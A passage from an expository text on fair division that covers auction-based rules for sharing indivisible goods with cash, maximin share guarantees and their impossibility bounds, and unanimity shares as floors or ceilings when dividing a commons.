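With two agents, this is the average of Maxmin and minMax. Frugal's Maxmin is 1 and her minMax is 1/2, so she can secure 3/4. Greedy's are 1/2 and 0, so he can secure 1/4. Both bid 1/2, and each gets 1/4 less than their unanimity utility, so the rule splits the shortfall equally.

In the example with the candlesticks, the guarantees are 30 for Ann and 150 for Bob. Ann bids 40 and Bob bids 100, so Bob becomes the Divider and pays Ann 50. He puts one candlestick in each bundle, and since both agents find the two bundles equally good, no more money changes hands. Ann ends up with a total value of 60 and Bob with 150.

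In a second version of the rule, each agent proposes a partition and an auction selects one of the proposals, so nobody bids to become the Divider. This guarantees each agent the average of what she could secure under the n proposals. Her own proposal is worth her Maxmin, and in the worst case the others are worth only her minMax, so the guarantee is the same as in the first version. The second version takes longer, but it compares all the proposals before choosing one.

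### Bid and Sell

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's other rule uses prices. With two agents, it works as follows:

1. Each agent bids to become the Seller. The lower bidder wins, and her bid x is the total price of all the goods.
2. The Seller sets a price for each good so that the prices add up to x.
3. The Buyer buys any goods he wants at these prices, possibly all or none. The Seller keeps the rest and the money.

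A Seller is better off with a higher total price and a Buyer with a lower one, so the lowest bid gives the other agent the best terms and therefore wins. An agent's safe bid is the total price at which both roles guarantee her the same utility.

Suppose there are m identical goods. If Frugal becomes the Seller with a bid of x, her safe choice is to charge x/m for each good. If the Buyer takes everything, she gets x. If he leaves at least one good, she gets utility 1 from that good, plus any money he pays. So she secures x if x is at most 1. If she becomes the Buyer because the other bid was just below x, at least one good costs x/m or less, and buying it secures her 1 − x/m. The two amounts are equal at x = m/(m + 1), which is also her guarantee.

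If Greedy becomes the Seller, the worst case is that the Buyer takes only the cheapest good, which makes the rest worthless to Greedy. By setting equal prices, he secures x/m. If he becomes the Buyer, he can buy everything for at most x, which secures him at least 1 − x. These amounts are equal at the same bid, x = m/(m + 1), where each is only 1/(m + 1). With nine goods, Frugal can secure 0.9 and Greedy 0.1, which are 0.1 and 0.4 less than their respective unanimity utilities.

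With the two candlesticks, the guarantees are 40 for Ann and 133⅓ for Bob. Ann's safe bid is 60 and Bob's is 133⅓, so Ann becomes the Seller and charges 30 for each candlestick. Bob buys one, and Ann ends up with 40 and Bob with 170.

With three or more agents, the highest bidder becomes the Buyer, and each of the others sets prices that add up to their own bid. The Buyer pays every Seller's price for each good he takes, and then leaves. The remaining agents start again with the remaining goods. In an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, three agents share three identical goods:

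| | Value of 1, 2 and 3 goods | Guarantee | First bid | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 5, 5, 5 | 3 | 3 | 3.56 |
| Eva | 0, 4, 6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3.25 |
| Finn | 1, 3, 6 | 1.88 | 2.06 | 2.19 |

Dora makes the highest bid and becomes the Buyer. Eva charges 0.75 per good and Finn charges 0.69, so Dora pays 1.44 for one good and leaves. With two goods left, Eva bids 2.67 and Finn bids 1.5, so Eva buys both goods from Finn for 1.5. This division is efficient, with a total value of 9.

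Neither rule requires participants to report much information. With ten goods, a Seller names a bid and ten prices instead of a value for every possible bundle. But she still needs to consider her values for all the bundles to work out her safe bid, which becomes difficult when there are many different goods.

### How far the rules depart from the proportional share

Both rules promise subadditive agents at least the proportional share and superadditive agents at most that much. At the extremes, Bid and Sell usually departs further from it. With five agents and 20 goods, the promises are these percentages of the value of the whole:

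| | Frugal | Greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional share | 20 | 20 |
| Divide and Choose | 36 | 4 |
| Bid and Sell | 83 | 1.2 |
| Unanimity utility | 100 | 20 |

The guarantee under Divide and Choose is always at least 1/n of the proportional share and less than twice that share. The guarantee under Bid and Sell has neither limit. Greedy's guarantee under Bid and Sell is positive, but at 1.2 percent it is small for someone with an equal right to the goods.

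But Divide and Choose sometimes ignores differences that seem to matter. In an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, there are 20 red and 20 blue gloves, half of each colour for the left hand and half for the right. Eva needs one left and one right glove of any colour, whereas Finn needs all the red gloves or all the blue ones. Both have a Maxmin of 1 when there are two agents, because two Evas or two Finns could split the gloves and both be satisfied. Both have a minMax of 0, because the worst partition for Eva puts all the left gloves in one bundle, and the worst for Finn splits both colours. Divide and Choose therefore guarantees each of them 1/2, although Eva needs only two gloves and Finn needs 20. Bid and Sell guarantees Eva 10/11 and Finn 1/11.

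The order reverses when values are closer to additive. Suppose two agents share two goods that are worth 1 together and whose separate values add up to z. Divide and Choose guarantees an agent (1 + z)/4, which equals 1/2 only if z is 1. Bid and Sell guarantees 1/2 for any z from 0.5 to 1.5. For example, someone who values each of two bookends at 0.4 and the pair at 1 can secure 0.45 under Divide and Choose and 0.5 under Bid and Sell.

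The 2022 version of the paper has a more general result for two agents and m identical goods. Bid and Sell guarantees exactly half the value of the whole to anyone who, for every k, values k goods at between k/(2m) and 1/2 + k/(2m) of the whole. With ten goods, for example, five may be worth anything from 25 to 75 percent of the whole. The rule therefore guarantees the proportional share unless the goods are strong complements or substitutes.

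### The conflict with no-envy

When each person got one object, every envy-free division gave everyone their unanimity utility. With bundles, requiring no envy can keep the guarantee far below that level, as it does for Frugal and Greedy. If one of them takes all the goods, the only envy-free payment is 1/2, so Frugal gains nothing from her flexibility. If each gets some of the goods, both find the two bundles equally good, so any payment would make the payer envious, and Greedy gets 0. Bogomolnaia and Moulin conclude that a rule whose guarantee is both positive and responsive must sometimes choose a division that causes envy.

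They also show that a rule that always chooses an efficient and envy-free division guarantees exactly minMax. It can't guarantee less, because an envy-free share is always worth at least minMax, as with cakes.

The proof that it can't guarantee more is short if there are two agents and each extra good raises a bundle's value to Ann. Let S and T be the two bundles in the partition with the lowest total value to her.

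- If neither bundle is empty, suppose that Bob needs one of them and has no use for both. He values each at the same large amount more than Ann does. Efficiency then requires that each get one bundle. Both agree on how much better one bundle is than the other, so any payment that doesn't exactly make up for this difference makes one of them envious. With the right payment, Ann gets the average of u(S) and u(T), which is her minMax.
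- If one bundle is empty, suppose that Bob wants only the complete set and values it slightly more than Ann does. He gets everything, and the only payments that avoid envy are about half of its value. Ann therefore gets barely more than u(A)/2, which is her minMax in this case.

The candlesticks are an example of the first case. Bob values either one at 190 more than Ann does, so efficiency gives each of them one, and any payment from Bob would make him envy Ann. She is left with 10, a tenth of what the pair is worth to her. The table compares this division with the results of safe play under the three rules:

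| | Ann | Bob | Total | Does anyone envy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient, envy-free division | 10 | 200 | 210 | no |
| Bid and Sell | 40 | 170 | 210 | Bob |
| Divide and Choose | 60 | 150 | 210 | Bob |
| Bundled auction | 100 | 100 | 200 | no |

Because of complements, an efficient rule in this example can't even promise the proportional share of 50 without causing envy. If an agent's values are subadditive, an envy-free share is worth at least the proportional share to her. If two agents both have superadditive values, a division that gives both their proportional share is envy-free. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) proves both facts for goods without cash, and the same argument works with payments that add up to zero.

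### How much value safe play collects

Agents who play safe reveal only part of their preferences, so the rule may not find an efficient division. Divide and Choose can be especially inefficient when one agent values every good much more than the others do. Suppose three heirs share three identical goods. Ann values each at 1, and the other two value them at almost nothing, with a second good worth even less to them than the first. Ann's values are additive, so she gains nothing from being the Divider and bids 0 for the role. One of the others wins it and puts one good in each bundle. The total value is then barely more than 1, but it would be 3 if Ann got everything. Under Bid and Sell, an agent's bid depends on how much she values the goods, and Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that safe play gives all the goods to an agent like Ann.

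Their paper also reports simulations with two agents and up to seven goods, in which all agents played safe. The table gives the average percentage of the highest possible total that each rule collected:

| Values of the two agents | Bid and Sell | Divide and Choose |
|---|---|---|
| both subadditive | 95–99 | 80–90 |
| both superadditive | 95–99 | 65–75 |
| one of each | 95–99 | 45–60 |

The experiments come from Anand Kumar's doctoral thesis at the University of Glasgow, *Games, Fair and Square* (2026). The program drew a random number from 1 to 100 for each agent and good. An agent's value for a bundle was a function of the sum of her numbers for the goods in it. The function was concave (such as a square root) for subadditive agents and convex (such as a power between 1 and 1.5) for superadditive ones. Exact safe bids in Bid and Sell are hard to compute, so the program approximated them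 by trying evenly spaced bids and searching for good prices at each one. The number of possible divisions grows so fast that the final thesis limits these experiments to five goods and three agents. It also finds that Bid and Sell collects the most, although its lead shrinks when agents are superadditive, because the bundled auction then does well too.

These random values are much less extreme than those of Frugal and Greedy. A bundle's value depends only on a sum, so no two particular goods belong together the way a left and a right glove do. The percentages are also averages for cases where nobody tries to exploit information about the others.

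For additive values, the thesis reports the opposite ranking. Bid and Sell's share of the highest total falls to about half when there are many goods, and Divide and Choose does better. A programming error probably caused this result. In the published pseudocode, the Buyer compares the value of each good with the Seller's price for all the goods together, and so buys far too little. A safe Seller with additive values and one opponent would charge half her own value for each good, and the Buyer would take every good that he values at more than half of what the Seller does. If there are many goods and the two agents' values for each are independent and uniformly distributed, this achieves about 94 percent of the highest total, whereas dividing the goods without regard to the other agent's tastes achieves about 75 percent.

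## Indivisible goods without cash: the maximin share

With cash, the notary could promise every heir one nth of what the estate is worth to her, even when the goods couldn't be divided. But some heirs have no savings, and universities don't let students buy seats in popular courses from each other. If two heirs inherit only a house and neither can pay the other, no rule can promise both of them half its value, even if they agree on what it is worth.

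As the first section showed, the unanimity utility already accounts for this problem, because it is 0 for both heirs. When goods are indivisible and there is no cash, the unanimity utility is usually called the *maximin share*, or MMS.

*The Combinatorial Assignment Problem* (Budish 2008, published in a journal in 2011) introduced the term "maximin share" in a study of how business schools assign course seats. An agent's maximin share is her Maxmin utility from the earlier sections, the most she can guarantee herself if she divides the goods into n bundles and picks last. In Budish's example, two people share a big diamond, a small diamond, a pretty rock and an ugly rock. The divider pairs the big diamond with the ugly rock and the small diamond with the pretty rock, which guarantees her a diamond. If one person instead chooses first and takes both diamonds, the other gets less than her maximin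 share.

### Computing the maximin share

Suppose Ann and two other heirs, all with additive values, share a piano, a car, a painting, a necklace and a clock, which Ann values at 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4. Her proportional share is a third of the total of 30, or 10. But any split of the five goods into three bundles leaves at least one bundle with at most one good, worth at most 8 to her. Splitting them into the piano, the car with the clock, and the painting with the necklace gives bundles worth 8, 11 and 11, so her maximin share is 8. With cash, three heirs with her values could each get 10.

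Two agents with additive values can always secure their maximin shares by divide and choose. The cutter secures hers just as with cakes. The chooser secures his because his preferred bundle is worth at least half of the total to him, and his maximin share is at most half.

The same method works for any number of agents if all but one have the same values. The identical agents agree on a partition into n bundles, and the other agent picks the bundle he values most, which is worth at least one nth of the total to him. The identical agents take the rest. So if three agents can't all get their maximin shares, no two of them have the same values.

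### Three people whose partitions conflict

For some time it seemed that a division giving everyone their maximin share might always exist. Sylvain Bouveret and Michel Lemaître ran extensive simulations and found one in every trial. *Fair Enough* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Wang, 2018) reports that several groups of researchers searched for a counterexample by computer and failed. Kurokawa and colleagues then constructed one by hand, with three agents and twelve goods. Everyone's maximin share is 4,055,000, and every division leaves someone with at most 4,054,999.

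*A tight negative example for MMS fair allocations* (Feige, Sapir and Tauber, 2021) gives a smaller example with a larger gap. Ann, Bob and Cem share nine goods, arranged in three rows: ABC, DEF and GHI.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 12 | 19 | 9 |
| Bob | 1 | 16 | 22 | 26 | 4 | 9 | 13 | 20 | 9 |
| Cem | 1 | 15 | 23 | 25 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 |
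| Highest value | 1 | 16 | 23 | 26 | 4 | 10 | 13 | 20 | 9 |

Each person values all the goods together at 120 and can split them into three bundles worth 40 each. Ann uses the rows ABC, DEF and GHI. Bob uses the columns ADG, BEH and CFI. Cem uses BD, CEG and AFHI. Everyone's maximin share is therefore 40.

To see that they can't all get 40, look at the last row of the table, which adds up to 122. If everyone gets 40 or more, each bundle must be worth at least 40 at these highest values, so none can be worth more than 42. Very few partitions pass this test:

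1. No single good is worth 40. The only pair worth between 40 and 42 is BD, at 42. If someone gets BD, the other two bundles must be worth exactly 40 each. The bundle with C, worth 23, needs another 17, and the only way to reach it is with E and G. This is Cem's partition.
2. Otherwise, all three bundles contain three goods. The only suitable bundles with I are GHI and CFI, both worth 42, so the other two bundles must again be worth exactly 40. The bundle with D needs another 14, which can come from E and F or from A and G. This leaves only Ann's rows and Bob's columns.

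None of the three partitions works. If the bundles are Ann's rows, Bob and Cem both value GHI at 42 and each of the other two rows at 39, so one of them gets only 39. If they are Bob's columns, Ann and Cem both want CFI. If they are Cem's bundles, Ann and Bob both want BD.

Someone therefore gets at most 39, or 39/40 of her maximin share. No example with three agents can use fewer than nine goods, because Feige and colleagues prove that n agents can all get their maximin shares when there are at most n + 5 goods. They also prove that with nine goods or fewer and whole-number values, everyone can get their maximin share if nobody's values add up to more than 119.

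*Improved Impossibility Bounds for Maximin Share Allocations* (Ezra and Garbuz, 2026) widened the gap with an example of four agents and eleven goods. Two agents value the goods at 1, 17, 3, 10, 1, 10, 7, 7, 7, 3 and 18, and the other two at 1, 14, 5, 10, 1, 9, 6, 7, 7, 5 and 19. Everyone's maximin share is 21. A program checked all 4¹¹ divisions, about 4.2 million, and found that each gives at least one agent goods they value at 20 or less.

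In all three examples, every agent can split the goods into bundles that she values exactly equally, so her maximin share equals her proportional share. But the agents' equal splits are incompatible. With a cake, we can move the cuts slightly to accommodate another person, but here every allocation gives at least one agent less than her share.

### What fraction everyone can get

A rule that can't guarantee everyone the full maximin share can still guarantee a fraction of it. This is an advantage over the proportional share, since when two heirs divide one house, one of them gets nothing and no positive fraction of the proportional share can be guaranteed.

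Kurokawa and colleagues showed that everybody can always get more than 2/3 of their maximin share. Most later proofs combine two steps, which Heidari, Kaviani and colleagues (2025) describe in *Improved Maximin Share Guarantee for Additive Valuations*. First, some agents leave with one or a few large goods. Then the others share the smaller goods by a version of the moving knife in which goods go into a bag one at a time. A simple version already guarantees 2/3:

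1. Assume that all agents rank the goods in the same order. This costs nothing, because the trick of dealing out ranks and letting agents pick real goods in that order, which helped to bound cash subsidies, works here too. Scale each agent's values so that her maximin share is 1.
2. If somebody values a single good at 2/3 or more, she takes it and leaves. The good was in only one of the n bundles of each other agent's best partition, so the others still have n − 1 bundles worth at least 1.
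3. If somebody values the nth and (n + 1)th best goods together at 2/3 or more, where n is the number of agents still present, she takes both and leaves. In Ann's best partition, two of the n + 1 best goods must share a bundle. If she swaps those two for the nth and the (n + 1)th, none of her other bundles gets worse, so she too still has n − 1 bundles worth at least 1.
4. When neither step applies any more, everyone values every good at less than 2/3, and every good after the nth at less than 1/3.
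5. Put each of the n best goods in its own bag. Add the smaller goods to the first bag, one at a time, until somebody values it at 2/3 or more. She takes it and leaves. Then fill the next bag in the same way.
6. An agent who stays valued the bag at less than 2/3 before the last good went in, and that good at less than 1/3, so the whole bag is worth less than 1 to her. She values all the goods at n or more, so when k bags have gone, the rest is worth more than n − k to her. The other waiting bags hold less than 2/3 each, which leaves more than 1 to fill the current bag.

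To go beyond 2/3, researchers have looked for more combinations of large goods that an agent can safely take, and have refined the choice of who gets a bag when several agents want it. Mohammad Ghodsi and colleagues reached 3/4 in 2018. Hannaneh Akrami and Jugal Garg raised this only to 3/4 + 3/3836 in 2024, so many texts still give the record as a little over 3/4. Heidari and colleagues then reached 10/13, and Xin Huang and Shengwei Zhou reached 7/9 in November 2025, with a fast algorithm that gets as close to 7/9 as desired.

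Better fractions are known for three and four agents:

| Number of agents | Always possible | Not always possible |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | the full share | – |
| 3 | 11/12 | more than 39/40 |
| 4 | 4/5 | more than 20/21 |
| any number | 7/9 | more than 20/21 |

In practice, groups can usually do much better than these worst cases. Kurokawa and Procaccia helped build Spliddit, a fair division website that started in 2014 and had over 110,000 users by September 2017. For indivisible goods, users spread a fixed number of points over the items. The site originally looked for an envy-free division, then for a proportional one. If neither existed, it looked for the division that gave everyone the highest feasible fraction of their maximin share, which the theorem guaranteed would be more than 2/3. Since 2016 the site has instead maximised the product of the users' values for what they receive.

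### Large groups come close to the full share

The bound of 20/21 comes from a group of four, so it doesn't limit what a group of a thousand can achieve. *Approximate MMS allocations for large number of agents* (Feige and Grinberg, 2026) proves that for every fraction below 1, all sufficiently large groups can give everyone that fraction of their maximin share. *(1 − ε)-MMS Allocations* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) independently proves the same result, with polynomial-time algorithms and a version for chores. Both proofs were released in late November 2026.

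The nine-good example suggests why having more agents and goods helps. Suppose there are 100 copies of each good and 300 agents, of whom 100 have Ann's values, 100 have Bob's and 100 have Cem's. Everyone's maximin share is still 40. Splitting 33 sets of the nine goods into Bob's columns serves 99 Bobs, and splitting another 33 into Cem's bundles serves 99 Cems. Splitting the other 34 sets into Ann's rows gives 102 bundles. The last Bob and the last Cem each take a copy of GHI, worth 42 to each of them, and the 100 Anns take the remaining 100 bundles. With only three agents, Bob and Cem competed for the single GHI bundle, but here there are 34 of them.

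Feige and Grinberg's proof turns this into a general method. They call a good large for an agent if it is worth at least 1/q of her maximin share, where q is a large number. They round the values of large goods down slightly so that only a limited number of values remain. Suppose for now that all goods are large and fall into a fixed number of types, and that each agent values goods of the same type equally. The agents then fall into a limited number of classes whose members have identical values, so if the group is large, at least one class is too. Let this be Ann's class, and suppose that everyone else is like Bob.

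1. Ann's best partition and Bob's contain the same goods and the same number of bundles. Call a group of Ann's bundles and a group of Bob's *matched* if they also have this property, meaning that they contain equally many bundles and equally many goods of each type. The goods in one group can then be rearranged into the other. In the example, three rows match three columns.
2. Both partitions can be split completely into small matched groups, or *blocks*. If a matched pair contains a smaller matched pair, removing the smaller one leaves another matched pair, so one can keep splitting until no smaller pairs are left. A lemma that Leonard Dickson published in 1913 implies that there are only finitely many kinds of pairs that can't be split further. Their size therefore has a limit that doesn't depend on the number of agents.
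3. Start with Ann's partition and rearrange one block after another into Bob's bundles, giving these to the Bobs. Stop when fewer Bobs are left than the next block would serve.
4. The few remaining Bobs choose from Ann's remaining bundles. These could be rearranged into Bob's own bundles, so on average they are worth at least his maximin share to him. No bundle is worth more than a fixed multiple of that share, so at least a fixed fraction of them must be good enough. In a large group, this fraction amounts to more bundles than there are Bobs left. The Anns take the rest.

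With more than two classes, the blocks that suit Bob may overlap with those that suit Cem. Feige and Grinberg choose blocks with a linear program, which has so few constraints that its solution uses nearly all blocks either completely or not at all. If the number of types grows with the group, they divide the ranked list of goods into a few intervals and treat the goods in each interval as almost interchangeable. When all goods are large, everyone gets the full maximin share, measured by the rounded values. The result is approximate only because of the rounding and the small goods.

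This proof applies only to very large groups. With two classes of agents, three types of goods and at most ten goods in a bundle, the paper's bounds require about 2.9 billion agents. For groups of ordinary size, 7/9 remains the best known general guarantee.

Ezra and Garbuz showed that the shortfall can't vanish quickly as the number of agents grows. For every sufficiently large n, they construct a group of n agents in which somebody always loses at least a fraction of order 1/(log n)² of her maximin share. The earlier bound, from Feige and colleagues, was 1/n⁴, which shrinks far faster. But the constant in the new bound is tiny, so for 65,536 agents the proven loss is only about one part in 80 million.

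Here too, every agent could split the goods into n bundles of equal value. Each agent has a list of k labels out of 2k, where k is proportional to log n, and any two lists differ in at least a quarter of their entries. Most bundles are simple, but two special goods, P and Q, need many small goods to go with them. Whoever gets Q needs nearly all the small goods of one kind that are on her list, which pushes the matching small goods of another kind into the bundle with P. Whoever gets P can accept those goods only if they are on her own list, so the two lists would have to be almost the same, which the construction rules out.

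The construction needs only on the order of log n more goods than agents. Feige (2026), in *On MMS allocations with few items*, proved that no smaller order is possible. If the number of extra goods is below a certain multiple of log n, a large group can always divide the goods so that everyone gets their full maximin share, even if values are not additive.

### Values that are not additive

When valuations are not additive, it may be impossible to promise any positive fraction of the maximin share. Suppose Ann and Bob inherit a red cup and saucer and a blue cup and saucer. Ann needs a cup and saucer of the same colour, while Bob needs two cups or two saucers. Each values a bundle at 1 if it meets their need and at 0 otherwise. Two people with Ann's needs could each get a matching set, and two people with Bob's needs could each get a pair, so Ann and Bob both have a maximin share of 1. But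 if Ann gets a matching set, Bob is left with one cup and one saucer, and if Bob gets a pair, Ann is left with two colours.

If an incomplete set is worth half as much as a complete one, the values become subadditive. One of the two agents still misses out on a complete set, so no rule can promise two agents with subadditive values more than half of their maximin shares. Christodoulou, Christoforidis and colleagues (2025) proved in *Maximin Share Guarantees for Few Agents with Subadditive Valuations* that half is always possible for up to four agents, and for larger groups with only two different valuations among them.

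For more agents, *Toward Constant-Factor Maximin Share Guarantees for Subadditive Valuations* (Li and Sun, 2026) gives the best known guarantee. It shrinks as n grows, but extremely slowly, because it depends on how many times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1. For 65,536 agents, this number is 4 and the guarantee is 1/30 of the maximin share. Nobody knows whether a fixed fraction can be guaranteed for every n.

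Two narrower classes of values do allow fixed fractions. If each extra good adds less the more an agent already has (*submodular* values), everyone can get 10/27 of their maximin share. Li and Sun prove that everyone can get 5/16 in a broader class, where a bundle's value is the highest of several additive estimates.

### Promises the allocator can keep

Guaranteeing a fixed fraction of the maximin share, such as 7/9, is feasible for additive values, but it gives agents a reason to lie. Suppose three heirs share four goods, which Ann values at 9, 9, 9 and 8. Her maximin share is 9, so the allocator must give her a bundle worth at least 7, and may give her just the good worth 8. If she claims that this good is worthless to her, her maximin share is still 9, but the allocator must now give her at least one of the other three goods, so she is guaranteed 9 instead of 8.

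Babaioff and Feige therefore looked for feasible promises that are *self-maximizing*, meaning that no false report can raise the value an agent is sure to get. The full maximin share is self-maximizing (see the first section) but not feasible. They proved that for every feasible promise there is a feasible, self-maximizing one that is at least as good for every agent. For additive values, they constructed a feasible, self-maximizing promise worth at least 2n/(3n − 1) of the maximin share. This fraction is 3/4 for three agents and falls towards 2/3 as n grows.

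*The Power of Share-Based Notions in Proving Envy-Based Fairness Guarantees* (Akrami, Feige and colleagues, 2026) studies a promise that works whenever an extra good never makes a bundle worth less. Ann's *residual maximin share* is the largest amount t such that, if any k bundles that she values at less than t each are removed, she can still divide the remaining goods into n − k bundles worth at least t each. An agent needs this property in Kuhn's rule for cakes, where one person cuts and others may leave with pieces that she rejected. The rule therefore gives everyone their residual maximin share. The promise is also self-maximizing.

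The residual maximin share can be lower than the maximin share. Suppose three heirs share six goods, which Ann values at 3, 3, 3, 1, 1 and 1. Her maximin share is 4, because she can pair each large good with a small one. But if someone leaves with the three small goods, two people have to share the three large ones, and one of them gets at most one good, worth 3. Ann's residual share is therefore 3, or three quarters of her maximin share. Qin (2026) proved in *Residual Maximin Share* that three quarters is the lowest possible ratio for three or four agents with additive values. The lowest ratio is 5/7 for five or six agents and approaches 2/3 as the number of agents grows. If goods can be substitutes, the residual share may be as little as 1/n of the maximin share, where n is the number of agents.

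Another approach, due to Budish, is to promise each agent the maximin share she would have if one more person shared the goods. This is her 1-out-of-(n + 1) share, where a *1-out-of-d* share is the value of the worst bundle in her best partition of the goods into d bundles. She can't raise the value this promise guarantees her by lying, for the same reason as with the full maximin share.

A 1-out-of-d share can be better or worse than a fraction of the maximin share. If Ann's four goods are worth 9, 9, 9 and 8, her 1-out-of-4 share is 8, while seven ninths of her maximin share is 7. But if there are only three goods, each worth 9, her 1-out-of-4 share is 0 because one of the four bundles must be empty.

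Budish's procedure gives students approximately this promise by creating a few extra course seats or leaving a few unfilled. At Harvard Business School, the bound on this error corresponds to 11 seats in one course, or 3 seats in each of 13 courses, out of about 4,500 seats each semester. Heirs can't add a second piano to an estate, so they need an exact division. Kurokawa and colleagues found a method that gives three agents at least their 1-out-of-4 shares, and Schwerdtfeger proved in 2026 that four agents can always get their 1-out-of-5 shares. Whether n + 1 bundles are enough for every n is unknown. In *Almost-MMS allocations with small agent redundancy*, Feige and Grinberg (2026) proved that the number of extra bundles needed grows no faster than the square of log n. Earlier bounds grew in proportion to n.

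## When the unanimity share is a ceiling instead of a floor

So far, the agents have divided something that already exists, such as a cake or an estate. In other problems, the total depends on what the agents do. If Ann and Bob run a workshop, its output depends on how much work each puts in, and if they share a water supply, its cost depends on how much each uses. Ann's unanimity share of the output is half of what the workshop would produce if Bob put in as much work as she does. Depending on the technology, the partners can agree either that nobody will get less than their unanimity share or that nobody will get more.

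### The model

Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2024), in *Dividing a Commons under Tight Guarantees*, describe each agent by a *type*, a number x between L and H that can stand for hours of work, litres of water or the value of a house to an heir. A function W(x₁, …, xₙ) gives the total benefit or cost that the agents must share. W is symmetric, so the total doesn't depend on which agent has which type. The agents can split it in any way, including by paying each other. The unanimity share of type x is una(x) = W(x, …, x)/n.

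A *lower guarantee* is a floor for each type's share, like the guarantees in earlier sections, and an *upper guarantee* is a ceiling, like those for the heirs' painting. The n floors must always add up to at most W, and the n ceilings to at least W. When all n agents have type x, these conditions put una(x) between the floor and the ceiling for x. So if the unanimity share is feasible as a floor, it is the only tight floor, and the same holds for ceilings.

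Bogomolnaia and Moulin want to get as close as possible to John Locke's idea that people should receive the fruit of their own labour. If W were a sum of separate contributions from each agent, everyone could receive their own. Otherwise an agent's share has to depend on the other agents, and a tight floor and ceiling limit how much it can vary with them.

### When differences help and when they hurt

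W is *submodular* if raising one agent's type adds less to the total when another agent's type is larger, and *supermodular* if it adds more. If W depends only on the sum of the types, it is submodular when returns are diminishing and supermodular when they are increasing.

Suppose the workshop produces √(x₁ + x₂), Ann contributes 0 and Bob contributes 2. If both contributed 0, the output would be 0, and if both contributed 2, it would be 2. Their unanimity shares are half of each output, so Ann's is 0 and Bob's is 1. The actual output is 1.41, so both can get their unanimity share with 0.41 left over.

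Now suppose the workshop produces (x₁ + x₂)², Ann contributes 1, and Bob contributes 3. Two people like Ann would produce 4 and two like Bob would produce 36, so the unanimity shares are 2 and 18. They add up to 20, but the output is only 16. At least one partner must get less than their unanimity share, but neither needs to get more than theirs.

The definition of submodularity explains this. Let a and b be two types, with a smaller than b. Replacing an a by a b adds less if the other agent is a b than if the other agent is an a:

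W(b, b) − W(a, b) ≤ W(a, b) − W(a, a).

Rearranging and dividing by 2 gives una(a) + una(b) ≤ W(a, b), so the unanimity share is a feasible floor. If W is supermodular, the inequalities reverse and the unanimity share is a ceiling.

Bogomolnaia and Moulin extend this to any number of agents by induction. Imaginary coin tosses give a shorter proof for a submodular W:

1. Pick two agents with different types and toss a fair coin to decide which of them adopts the other's type. By the inequality for two agents, with everyone else's type fixed, this can't raise the total on average.
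2. Repeat this until everyone has the same type.
3. Each toss involving Ann's original type is as likely to add a copy of it as to remove one, so the expected number of copies stays at 1. At the end there are either n copies or none, so the probability that everyone ends up with Ann's type is 1/n. (If k agents start with the same type, the probability for that type is k/n.)
4. The expected final total is therefore the average of W(xᵢ, …, xᵢ) over the n agents, which is the sum of their unanimity shares. By step 1, this is at most W(x₁, …, xₙ).

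The unanimity share is therefore the only tight lower guarantee if W is submodular and the only tight upper guarantee if W is supermodular. For example, W is submodular for the painting that several heirs want, because W is the highest of their values.

### Sharing costs

A ceiling on an agent's share limits her gain when agents divide output, but protects her when they divide costs. Suppose a repair shop serves three customers, one per day, and waiting costs Ann 30 a day, Bob 20 and Cem 10. The total cost is lowest when the shop serves Ann first and Cem last, at 30 + 40 + 30 = 100. This cost function is supermodular, so the unanimity share is a ceiling. Each customer's share is the cost of waiting two days, the average wait, which comes to 60 for Ann, 40 for Bob and 20 for Cem.

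Bogomolnaia and Moulin discuss François Maniquet's rule, under which each customer pays everyone behind them half of that person's daily waiting cost. Ann pays 10 to Bob and 5 to Cem, and Bob pays 5 to Cem. Including waiting, their costs are 45, 35 and 20, so nobody exceeds the ceiling.

Under diminishing returns, where each extra unit costs more to produce, the unanimity share is a floor on an agent's output but a ceiling on their costs. Either way, agents do at least as well as they would if everyone were like them. With increasing returns, they do at most that well.

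### Stand-alone guarantees

On the other side of the unanimity share there are usually infinitely many tight guarantees. Bogomolnaia and Moulin single out two, which they call *stand-alone* guarantees. One imagines that all the other agents have the lowest type and receive their unanimity shares, and gives an agent of type x the rest:

g_L(x) = W(x, L, …, L) − (n − 1)·una(L).

If the lowest type contributes nothing and produces nothing, g_L(x) is what the agent could produce alone. The other guarantee, g_H, uses the highest type instead.

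If W is submodular, g_L is a ceiling. If we start with everyone at type L and raise the agents to their actual types one at a time, each increase adds at most what it would add if all the others were still at L, so the n ceilings add up to at least W. The ceiling is tight because the ceilings add up to exactly W when all the others have type L. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows that g_L is a tight floor if W is supermodular.

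In the table, types range from 0 to 2 in the first workshop and from 0 to 3 in the second.

| | Ann | Bob | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Output √(x₁ + x₂), inputs 0 and 2** | | | **1.41** |
| Unanimity floor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ceiling g_L | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ceiling g_H | 0.41 | 1 | 1.41 |
| **Output (x₁ + x₂)², inputs 1 and 3** | | | **16** |
| Unanimity ceiling | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| Floor g_L | 1 | 9 | 10 |
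| Floor g_H | −2 | 18 | 16 |

In the first workshop, g_L gives Bob everything because Ann contributed nothing, while g_H gives him only his unanimity share and gives Ann 0.41 for no work. In the second workshop, g_H entitles Bob to 18 although the output is only 16, so Ann works and also has to pay him 2, in effect compensating him for not having a partner like himself.

The gap between the two guarantees can be very large. In an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, four agents each contribute between 1 and 5, and the output is the product of their contributions. The unanimity ceiling for an agent who contributes 5 is 625/4, or 156.25. The table shows that agent's floor under four different assumptions about the other three agents. Each floor is the output the agent would produce with those three, minus a constant that keeps the guarantees feasible.

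| Assumed contributions of the others | Floor for contributing 1 | Floor for contributing 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 (g_L) | 0.25 | 4.25 |
| 1, 1, 5 | −3.75 | 16.25 |
| 1, 5, 5 | −43.75 | 56.25 |
| 5, 5, 5 (g_H) | −343.75 | 156.25 |

All four floors are tight, so none is better than another for everyone. Floors lower in the table reward large contributions more and punish small ones more. Bogomolnaia and Moulin prove that, for any supermodular W, no tight floor distinguishes less between types than g_L or more than g_H.

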